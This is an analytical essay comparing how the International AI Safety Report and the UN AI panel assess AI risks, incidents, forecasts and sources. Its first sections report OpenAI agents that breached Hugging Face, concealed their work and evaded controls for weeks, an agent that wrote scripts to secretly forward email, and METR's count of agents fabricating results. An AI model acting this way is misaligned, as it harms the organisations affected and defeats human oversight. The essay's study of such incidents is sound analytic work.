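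In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further and describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". dpa-AFX used that word in its opening sentence, and Common Dreams used it in its headline. Common Dreams also quotes a narrower finding from the brief that the incident exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. For the evaluation, OpenAI had also made the models refuse fewer cyber requests. Failures at one company under those conditions are a serious warning, but they do not show that safeguards are failing everywhere.

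Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the brief's framing altogether. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since harmful shortcuts were the logical route to a fixed goal they had no legitimate way to reach. They would have treated the breach as a failure of corporate oversight, which they say liability law can already remedy. They also ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief, and worry that the choice makes an ordinary security failure look like a new class of risk.

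Tucker and colleagues are right that one case cannot show whether agents need their own category. But the Panel did not ignore the company's conduct. According to the Panel's press release, the "immediate lesson" is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and Tucker and colleagues quote a passage on civil liability from the brief. The Panel's mandate does not allow it to recommend that governments use civil liability. Tucker and colleagues' explanation also goes beyond the evidence, because without a root-cause investigation nobody can say how far the agents' conduct came from the impossible tasks, the training or something else.

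Tucker and colleagues have a stronger objection to the brief's language. They argue that a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training and the context, and should not be read as a record of intentions. The Panel explains that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply humanlike minds, but it also writes that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group, which sounds like a claim about motives. The objection is a good reason to leave out "willingly", but it does not undermine the finding on concealment, which rests partly on what the agents did. If an agent writes a plan and then carries it out, the text is useful evidence whether or not the agent had anything like an intention.

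Summaries can easily blur the distinction between a disclaimer and a finding. ABC Color reports that the agents' conduct demonstrates a lack of humanlike awareness, emotion and moral understanding, which probably presents the Panel's disclaimer as something it found.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The Panel found a real system that combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The Panel's finding does not directly contradict that judgement, because their Safety Report defines loss of control more strictly.

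The Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the Panel's requires only that humans lack *reliable* control. A company that could stop its agents nine times out of ten would therefore meet only the Panel's definition.

| Situation | Safety Report's definition | UN Panel's definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its instructions, and staff notice and stop it at once | No | Probably not |
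| Agents act against instructions for weeks before anyone notices, and staff then stop them | No | Arguably yes, until staff stop them |
| Nobody can stop or steer a system, and nobody knows how to | Yes | Yes |

The Hugging Face case belongs in the middle row. According to The Indian Express, the agents worked through several systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. OpenAI regained control after it discovered them, so the event does not meet the February definition. In its press release, the Panel says only that the conditions for loss of control came together, not that the event met its own definition.

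The case weakens the February judgement but does not refute it. Agents that coordinate, conceal their work and get past controls have several of the abilities that a lasting loss of control would require. But the published accounts do not show that they could have kept operating once OpenAI tried to stop them. The judgement also rested on evidence published before December 2025, whereas the model that drove the attack was internal and outsiders could not test it. The judgement may have been right about the systems of late 2025 but out of date by July.

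Others use the term differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the 2026 Safety Report, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the phrase for this incident, arguing that it obscures the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward function on a task that developers gave the AI, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. On 16 October, three US agencies introduced the term "control incidents" for significant uninstructed actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

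The American term has the practical advantage of describing an event without implying that control is gone for good. The next Safety Report could keep its strict definition for severe scenarios and report control incidents separately. For each incident, it could state how long the agents acted before anyone noticed and how long staff then needed to stop them. A government would learn more from those two periods than from a yes or no on whether loss of control had occurred.

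### When an incident becomes public

An assessment of an incident can be late because the company did not know about the incident, because it knew and waited, or because the assessors needed time. For the breach itself, OpenAI took seven days to find evidence that its agents were responsible and said so a day later. The technical reports came 36 days after that, and the Panel's brief came 26 days after the reports. If the count starts in May, detection took the longest. Fortune quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

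Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the breach publicly, three days before an internal tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the company could have chosen the date and content of the first public account. Public records therefore probably include a larger share of the incidents that harm another organisation than of those a developer finds and fixes internally.

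On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed an internal incident that had occurred a few weeks earlier. According to Hindustan Times, an agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. Nobody outside the company would have had reason to look for the incident. An assessment that closed at the end of October would have missed it, although it had probably happened by then.

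Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but could not know for sure, because reporting is still voluntary. He was speaking about federal policy. Some state laws do require reports, but those reports go mostly to officials. An international assessor has the same difficulty, because the absence of an earlier public case is weak evidence that none occurred.

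Asking companies directly can reveal much more. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, which drew on companies' private evidence, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or hiding what they had done. The incidents show that agents from more than one company were behaving this way before the July breach. The count alone doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because that also depends on how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of them anyone checked.

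### Counting incidents

The OECD runs a public monitor that lists AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, and AI hazards, in which it plausibly could. The monitor draws on news articles, and software writes much of its text. Each entry can help an assessor find an event, but counting the entries does not show how many events occurred.

The Hugging Face affair appears in at least two entries in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, describes a cyberattack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Ten days later, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) described overlapping events but classed them as a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had occurred yet. Anyone who added up the entries would count the affair twice, once as harm and once as potential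 harm. The monitor labels its summaries as AI-generated and carries a warning not to report its information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

entries = events × share that become public × average entries per public event

Suppose 200 events occur in each of two years. In the first year, a quarter become public and each of those leads to 1.2 entries on average, which gives 60 entries. In the second, half become public and heavier press coverage raises the average to 1.8, which gives 180. The count triples although the number of events stays the same. These figures are invented, but both changes are likely. The summer's events drew far more attention to misbehaving agents, and New York's and Illinois's reporting rules take effect in January 2027, so a rise in next year's counts would be hard to interpret.

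Assessors also have to decide what counts as one incident. They could count the July affair as one incident, as one for each organisation affected, or as about 1,200 if they counted every agent that used the message board separately. The UK institute's July tests, with 19 actions in 10 runs, raise the same question on a smaller scale. Any of these units can be reasonable, but a chart is meaningful only if it uses the same one throughout.

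The Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Eurasia Review argues for a common format that would record an agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the effects and how staff contained it. The format would also cover near misses. Both groups of assessors could start with a simpler shared table, with one row for each event and links to every report about it. The row for the Hugging Face affair would list the earliest known activity in May, OpenAI's tracing of the breach to its agents on 20 July and the first outside report on 26 August. It would also need to record that the outsiders had examined mainly one week.

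## Surveys, forecasts and scenarios

Governments have to plan for AI systems that nobody has built yet, but incident records only describe what has already gone wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore added two things to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report: forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and four OECD scenarios for 2030. Bengio writes in the foreword that these additions should help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. Past trends alone could not show that range because researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific capability will emerge.

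### The institute's forecasts

The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders every month. Members of the public and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) also take part. Respondents give numerical answers, and the institute usually reports each group's median.

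Most of the forecasts in the 2026 edition seem to come from this panel. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and a 50% chance that it would solve 75% of them by 2030. They also expected AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

A median forecast does not show how unsure individual experts are or how much they disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each of these made up about half of the variation in the forecasts. A panel in which everyone is unsure can have the same median as one in which half the members confidently expect 2030 and the other half 2060. In the second panel, at least half the members are badly wrong, and a government would want to know why they disagree.

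One forecast in the edition has a much weaker basis. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI could soon compress six years of progress into two. Experts gave a median probability of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The study appears to be the one in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest, so one expert changing their answer could move it noticeably. The edition's text should have given the sample size next to the 20%.

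### Four scenarios for 2030

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed the OECD's scenarios from a literature review, interviews with nine experts, and extrapolation of past trends. They used information up to October 2025 and revised the scenarios after comments from a larger OECD expert group.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What could lead there | Historical comparison |
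|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Limits to current methods, or a fall in investment | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks of hours or days | Smaller gains from larger models; shortages of data or energy | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Continued growth in computing power and new methods | Moore's law for computer chips |
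| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | The same growth, plus breakthroughs and AI that helps develop AI | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios, but the people they interviewed did not think the four were equally likely. The interviewees expected levels in 2030 that fit the two middle scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range was plausible. An annual assessment could report this, without inventing percentages, so that readers don't give each scenario a 25% chance.

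The month-long tasks in the third scenario also need a stated success rate. The indicative figures in the OECD paper assume a 50% success rate and vary widely between fields, with 24 days for software tasks but only two days for tasks with a simulated robot arm. Bengio and colleagues leave these figures out of their summary, so a reader could easily think that AI would do month-long tasks reliably enough for an employer to depend on it.

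In the fourth scenario, each doubling in the length of tasks happens 10% faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time, the time needed for n doublings is:

months = 10 × D × (1 − 0.9^n)

Starting in October 2025 with a seven-month doubling, this gives about 16 doublings by mid-2030, compared with eight at a steady pace, so tasks would be more than 200 times as long. All the doublings together can never take more than 70 months, so the formula gives tasks of infinite length by August 2031. It is suitable only for illustrating acceleration over a few years.

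The OECD's scenarios are also less independent of the Safety Report than the two institutional names suggest. The nine people interviewed included Bengio and six of the edition's senior advisers. Another works at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the secretariat, and members of the writing team also contributed. This overlap matters little for a list of possibilities, which mainly has to be broad enough, but it would matter if someone cited the OECD's view that all four scenarios are plausible as separate support for the same view in the Safety Report.

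### Forecasts against results

Outcomes are now available for some of the forecasts, and the early ones suggest that experts expected too little.

| Question | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May |
| FrontierMath, undergraduate level, in 2027 | 55% | 88% in the UN Panel's July 2026 report, possibly on other problems |

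The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that a panel made between 20 November and 20 December 2025, including for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. The question is about the best result, so the final answer for 2026 can't be below 33%.

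The size of the forecast's error is harder to judge because the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment below the institute's post. The best four models had each solved one when the question went out. GPT-5.2 later solved five, or 33%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 58%. The forecast was wrong, but the result does not show that AI was more than twice as good at hard programming as experts had expected.

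The time-horizon forecast looked too low even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert forecast a rise from the 1.5 hours recorded at the survey's start to 3.4 hours by the end of December. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, roughly in line with the long-run trend. METR published its May result three days before the survey closed, so some late respondents may have seen it.

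The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or less than nine months at the pace they assumed for 2026. Either they expected a sharp slowdown after 2026 or they did not compare their two answers. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

METR does not appear to have published a higher 80% figure by late November. Naam's critique from that month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, still treats Claude Mythos Preview as the latest point on METR's chart, although it puts the model at four hours. If no other robust measurement appears before January, 3.4 hours will look like a good forecast partly because nobody measured a better model. The difference between 3.4 and 3.1 hours is also too small to interpret. METR's *Impact of modelling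 assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that errors in estimating how long people need for each task probably push 80% horizons down. Most recent models also have lower 80% horizons when the publicly available tasks are excluded.

Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict near-term events, and 38 of the questions had been settled by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all subjects, superforecasters and the other participants were about equally accurate, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

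Some forecasts have been roughly accurate or too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth, and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. So an assessor can't correct expert forecasts by raising them all by a fixed amount.

Forecasts based on benchmarks can also overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam uses company data to estimate that AI completes 80% of tasks lasting about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though the OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because specialists do familiar work much faster than the programmers who set the benchmark's times. Even a tenfold gap would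 leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's comparison depends on how the companies chose and timed their tasks, but it is a good reason to ask forecasters about useful work as well as test scores.

The wording of a question can change the answer, too. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median date if that happens. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. A report that quotes only "2050" leaves out both this definition and the 20% chance that the panel won't reach such agreement before 2100.

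According to commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after treating panellists' predictions of each other's answers as probabilities of the outcomes themselves. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" doesn't necessarily believe that rapid progress has a 30% chance.

### How surveys and scenarios age

A survey's publication date can make its answers look newer than they are. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, collected answers in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. In that time, a capability that doubles every seven months would have grown eightfold, and one that doubles every four months about 38-fold.

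The delay makes the survey out of date, but its answers can still be useful. By September 2026, anyone could check the respondents' predictions for 2025 to see how accurate they were. The delay also matters less for questions about values, such as how much risk is acceptable, than for questions about what AI can do.

Repeating a survey with the same people shows how fast opinions change. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given that measured capabilities grew several times over in the same period, so a year-old survey of opinion on long-term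 impact may still be usable even when a year-old benchmark forecast is not.

Scenarios last longer than point forecasts because they cover more outcomes, but their starting point can go out of date. The OECD's paper appeared on the same day as the 2026 edition, with evidence up to October 2025, but its baseline capability ratings reflect systems from late 2024. The UK Government Office for Science explains in *AI Scenarios 2030* that it produced a new set because capabilities, investment and geopolitics had changed so much since 2023.

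The Safety Report could ask the institute to run a short round of questions just before the evidence cut-off, and could print the survey dates next to each result. It could also list the previous edition's forecasts with their outcomes, so that readers can judge how much weight the new forecasts deserve.

### Words for uncertainty

Most findings in the two assessments have no number attached, so readers depend on words such as "may" and "likely". The IPCC gives its authors two scales for expressing certainty. The first is confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high. Authors set it by combining how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) with how much agreement there is across the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). The second is likelihood, which authors normally use only if they have high confidence and can estimate a probability.

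| IPCC term (main ones) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Bengio and colleagues find that, if progress continues at its current rate, AI will be able to complete software tasks of several days by 2030. An IPCC author would probably assess the past trend and the forecast separately. The length of software tasks that AI can complete in tests has grown exponentially since 2019. "High confidence" seems fair for this trend, because six years of measurements support it, although mostly from one organisation, and few experts dispute it. There is much less evidence that the trend will last until 2030, and Bengio and colleagues find little consensus on it, so the forecast would get "low confidence" and no likelihood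 term. The original sentence expresses this uncertainty only through the word "if", which a hurried reader may miss.

Bengio and colleagues instead include sections on evidence gaps in their chapters, explaining what researchers don't know and why. For future capabilities, the gaps they list are weak methods of prediction, too little data on real-world limits such as energy, and minimal understanding of how far AI will speed up its own development. These sections are more useful than a label to someone planning research. But a minister who reads about a gap at the end of a chapter still won't know how far to trust a particular sentence near the beginning.

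The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports agreement on the document as a whole. The Panel's disclaimer describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. This is a reasonable way to get 40 people to publish within four months, but readers can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted a given statement, and critics have asked the Panel to show its disagreements. In the executive summary, for example, the Panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One official could read "may" as a 2% chance and another as 40%, and both would think they agreed with the Panel.

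The main argument for calibrated terms is that they make mistakes visible. Because the institute published a figure of 14%, readers can see that the LiveCodeBench forecast was too low. If it had written instead that substantial progress was plausible, almost any result would have fitted. Fixed terms also let governments compare editions, since a change from "low" to "medium" confidence means that the evidence has improved.

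A probability range can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Climate scientists can often base likelihoods on physical models and long records, but a likelihood for loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly reflect the opinions of the people estimating it. Readers may also take "low confidence", which describes the evidence, to mean "unlikely", and a government might then ignore a severe risk.

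In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave low confidence to a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but told governments that it could not rule this out because scientists do not understand ice sheets well enough. AI assessors could treat severe but poorly understood risks the same way, stating their confidence level and the reason for it without giving a likelihood. They could use confidence labels for perhaps twenty main findings and keep probabilities for questions that someone can later score.

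### Knowledge that experts cannot cite

A confidence level is harder to set when some experts know more than they are allowed to disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, and their staff may have known of unpublished results that contradicted the draft. Neither assessment group appears to have published a rule for this situation.

Ignoring such knowledge can make forecasts less accurate. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR changed its view after seeing the internal data. But Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the redactions meant readers had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

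Information from inside AI companies is not always good evidence. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considered it very weak evidence. Company reviewers also have an interest in how the assessment describes their products, and other reviewers can't challenge evidence they haven't seen.

A workable rule would let experts use private knowledge to make a claim more cautious, but not to add a new one. Suppose the edition lists a task as beyond current AI, but a reviewer knows that an unreleased model can do it. The writers could change "AI systems cannot do this" to "no published evidence shows that AI systems can do this", which is accurate whether or not the reviewer is right. If the writers believe the private evidence is too important to leave out, they could include it as expert judgement, state that readers cannot check it,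 and cap the confidence at medium.

Forecasting panels let company employees put probabilities on public questions without revealing their reasons, and the outcomes will later show whether their inside knowledge helped. The Forecasting Research Institute could report forecasts from frontier developers' employees separately if it has enough of them to protect their identities. Companies might still object, because a sudden shift in their employees' forecasts could reveal an unreleased model.

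## Choosing and checking sources

Whatever the experts know privately, most of an annual assessment has to rest on documents that readers can look up. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim version of the Safety Report, explained how the writers would choose them. He acknowledged that some sources had not passed peer review (checks by independent specialists before publication), because the field was moving so quickly. But the writers would cite only high-quality work, and he listed six criteria for it:

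- The authors make an original contribution that advances the field.
- They engage thoroughly with the existing literature, cite other people's work where appropriate and interpret it accurately.
- They discuss possible objections to their claims in good faith.
- They describe their methods clearly and discuss the choice of methods critically.
- They state the limitations of those methods clearly.
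- The work has been influential in the scientific community.

The January 2025 edition repeats the six points almost word for word but calls them "indicators" instead of "criteria". The softer word is probably more accurate, since few sources meet all six. The introduction to the 2026 edition does not include the list, though Bengio and colleagues may have applied the same standards.

The six points suit academic papers better than the documents an AI assessment often depends on. A system card is most useful in the weeks after its release, before it has had time to influence anyone, and its authors rarely engage with other people's research. More seriously, none of the six points requires that someone other than a source's authors has checked its data.

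### What the asterisk marks

The writers include company sources but mark them with an asterisk, both in the reference list and beside the citation number in the text. The definition of a company source has changed slightly with each version. It refers to preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

| Version | A reference gets an asterisk if |
|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | an AI company published it, or it is a preprint and at least half its authors work for one |
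| January 2025 | the same applies, but only for-profit AI companies count |
| February 2026 | a for-profit AI company published it, or more than half its authors work for one |

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio warned that the marking relied on the affiliations given in each publication and was not exhaustive.

Under the 2026 definition, a paper by a company's researchers should keep its asterisk after a journal accepts it, because peer review doesn't change who employs them. In practice, the asterisk seems to disappear. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of research on false statements by language models, had an asterisk in the interim report, when it was a preprint. It has none in the 2026 edition, which cites the journal version by the same 15 authors. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, has no asterisk either, although Google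 researchers wrote most of it.

Two runs of references from the 2026 list show how much the share of company sources varies.

| References | Mostly about | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | Individual AI systems | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| 140–227 | Capabilities, testing and forecasts | 27 of 88 (31%) |

The first share is high because 31 of the 33 references come from a single table of example AI systems. A developer's own document is a natural source to cite for its product's existence, so those asterisks are no cause for concern. The second share better reflects the evidence behind the arguments. Both runs come from early in a list of about 1,450 references, so neither percentage should be applied to the chapters on risks and risk management.

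An asterisk does not mean that a source is too favourable to AI. *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by researchers at Apple, has one, and it examines the limitations of language models' mathematical reasoning. Sources without an asterisk may still depend on the developers. METR's posts have none, although METR relies on access that companies provide for some of its work.

### Peer review and speed

Of the 88 references in the second run, 26 are peer-reviewed journal or conference papers and 35 are preprints. The other 27 are company reports, blog posts, online databases, research organisations' reports and a news story. None of the 26 peer-reviewed papers has an asterisk, although company employees wrote several of them.

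Accepting only peer-reviewed work would have been impractical. In their table of AI systems, Bengio and colleagues give 12 examples of language systems, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and cite no peer-reviewed papers for them. Eleven of the 12 references are developers' own documents or preprints by their staff, and the other is a preprint about Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model.

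Peer review can take a long time. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* appeared as a preprint in September 2023, and the journal version is dated 2025, at least 15 months later. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in the journal Nature that September. Even an eight-month delay makes a capability measure too low by a factor of four if it doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 2.2 if it doubles every seven months. The assessment's own delay adds to the error.

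Review improved the R1 paper by prompting DeepSeek to add details about its training data and the model's safety. The reviewed version came out before the evidence cut-off for the 2026 edition, but Bengio and colleagues list the company's own version. Just before the cut-off, the team could check whether widely cited papers have reviewed versions, which would take only a few minutes per paper.

Peer reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, and they usually cannot when a company has not released the model. They are better at finding unclear methods and overstated conclusions than at catching incorrect scores. A preprint published with its code and test questions may therefore be stronger evidence about an AI capability than a reviewed paper published with neither.

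The writers should decide how much review to require based on how fast the subject changes. They lose less by waiting a little longer for review on slow-moving subjects, such as AI's effects on jobs or critical thinking. For the capabilities of new models, they have little choice but to use unreviewed sources. They could mark these sources with a second symbol in the text, since readers currently have to look up each reference to see whether it was reviewed.

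### Tracing one claim

Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, and call this a key development since the 2025 edition. The closest match in their reference list is a 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind, marked with an asterisk. The company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

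| Test | What the source offers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The developer announced its own result | Weak |
| Method | New problems, marked by the contest's official graders; computing power not disclosed | Good |
| Replication | Outsiders could not run the same version of the model at the time; OpenAI reported the same score for a different system | Fair |
| Age | July 2025, about six months before the edition came out | Good |

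The claim is better supported than the asterisk suggests. The problems were new, so the system could not have memorised the answers, and Google DeepMind did not grade its own system's answers. OpenAI's result is weaker support because the company chose its own graders, three former medallists.

The wording could still mislead readers into thinking that the "leading AI systems" were products anyone could use, when neither company had put the version it tested on general sale. A more precise sentence would say that two companies reported gold-medal scores in July 2025 with unreleased systems, and that the contest's own graders had marked one system's answers. This would be only slightly longer and would still be accurate a year later.

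### Sources that change after publication

Sources need checking after the cut-off as well as before it, because the people responsible for them may correct them later. Three widely used measures of AI capability were corrected within five months of the 2026 edition's release on 3 February.

On 23 February, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so an assessor cannot simply adjust an old score to correct it. It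 would be safer to stop using the benchmark to compare the best models.

METR's correction was easier to deal with. In March it fixed an error in its time horizon estimates, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut equals about five or six weeks of progress. An assessor should update the figure but can still conclude that time horizons are growing quickly.

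In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors may not have affected scores, but if half of the flawed problems had wrong answers in the key, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 79% on the old version. A chart of FrontierMath scores over time should therefore show a break at that date. Part of the one-year rise that the UN Panel reported in July could come from the change, if the two scores are from different versions.

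The Safety Report's writers could not have known about these corrections, so none of them shows carelessness. All three organisations deserve credit for publishing their findings. If a benchmark has no reported errors, that may be because nobody has audited it.

### A paper MIT disowned

A correction can also remove a source. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described what happened when an American company with more than 1,000 researchers introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. It reported a 44% gain for the teams that used AI, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study*. Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had submitted the paper to the Quarterly Journal of Economics, but it had not passed peer review.

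MIT carried out a confidential review after others raised concerns about the paper's integrity. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, a statement of 16 May 2025, MIT concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, a web page that collects material on the case, quotes MIT as saying it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research".

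Stanford lists a version of the paper dated 26 November 2024, nine days before the cut-off for the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report. An assessment with that cut-off could have cited the paper in good faith and then needed a correction about four months after publication. The paper would probably have passed the six-point test, because it appeared to offer original data, had a long reference list and quickly became influential. Stanford's page also lists a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report on how generative AI is changing work, which suggests that the findings had reached advisers to American lawmakers before MIT spoke out.

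Peer review might not have caught the problem either, since reviewers usually see a paper's results, not the company records behind them. A rule against relying on a single study of one unnamed company would have protected an assessor better. No other researcher could have visited the company or collected the same data, however clearly the paper described its methods.

MIT asked arXiv, the website that hosted the preprint, to mark the paper as withdrawn. But according to NDTV's *MIT Retracts Popular Study Claiming AI Boosts Scientific Discoveries*, the university understood that only authors could request a withdrawal, and the author had not done so by the time of MIT's statement. Someone who checked only the preprint's page that day might have seen no warning. Software can compare a reference list with databases of retracted papers, but it would miss a case like this until someone added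 it to a database, and it would not cover most blog posts or system cards.

### Versions, corrections and second sources

Assessors can make later corrections easier by recording which version of each source they used. Both full editions of the Safety Report cite *OpenAI o1 System Card*, dated 2024. The entries look the same except for the dates in the file names, which show that the 2025 edition used a version from 17 September and the 2026 edition used one from 5 December. Most sources don't have even a dated file name. The preprint links in the 2026 list generally have no version number, so they lead to the latest version, which may differ from what the writers read. At least four of the 88 references in the sample lead to Epoch AI databases or charts that change as new data arrives, but their entries give only a year. An access date and an archived copy would solve this problem for every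 kind of source.

Some mistakes arise within the assessment itself. The list of acronyms in the January 2025 edition expands GPQA as "Grade School Quality Assessment". It actually stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", so a reader could mistake a very hard science test for one aimed at children. In the 2026 edition's table of AI systems, the entry for The AI Scientist-v2, a research agent, appears to cite two sources about unrelated products. Neither error affects a conclusion about risk, but both got through several rounds of review.

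Bengio and colleagues thank one person by name for help with quality control and formatting of citations. Others presumably checked sources in their own sections, but 1,450 references are a lot to monitor after publication. If one source in 200 needed a serious correction within a year, the team should expect about seven. Follow-up would be fairly easy because the references are numbered, so searching for a withdrawn paper's number finds every sentence that depends on it.

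The team could publish the results as a dated list of corrections on the project's website. Each entry would give the original sentence, the new wording, the reason, and whether any main finding had changed. A short entry is enough for a wrong acronym. If a withdrawn paper was the only support for a claim, the writers should remove the claim or find other evidence, and tell the governments that received the edition. Neither body appears to have published a rule on corrections, although the UN Panel plans to post updated versions of its first thematic brief.

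A developer's claim needs a correct citation and a second, independent source. A news story based on the same system card is not independent, nor is a database that copies the company's score. Findings can also depend too heavily on one research organisation. Epoch AI published 11 of the 88 references in the sample, so one error in its data could affect several findings that seem to have separate support.

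The team could not apply this rule to every reference. If 31% of the whole list had asterisks, about 450 sources would need checking, far too many for the two months between cut-off and publication. The team could reasonably apply the rule to the twenty or so main findings, and to any claim that a safeguard works or that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because companies benefit most when readers believe those claims.

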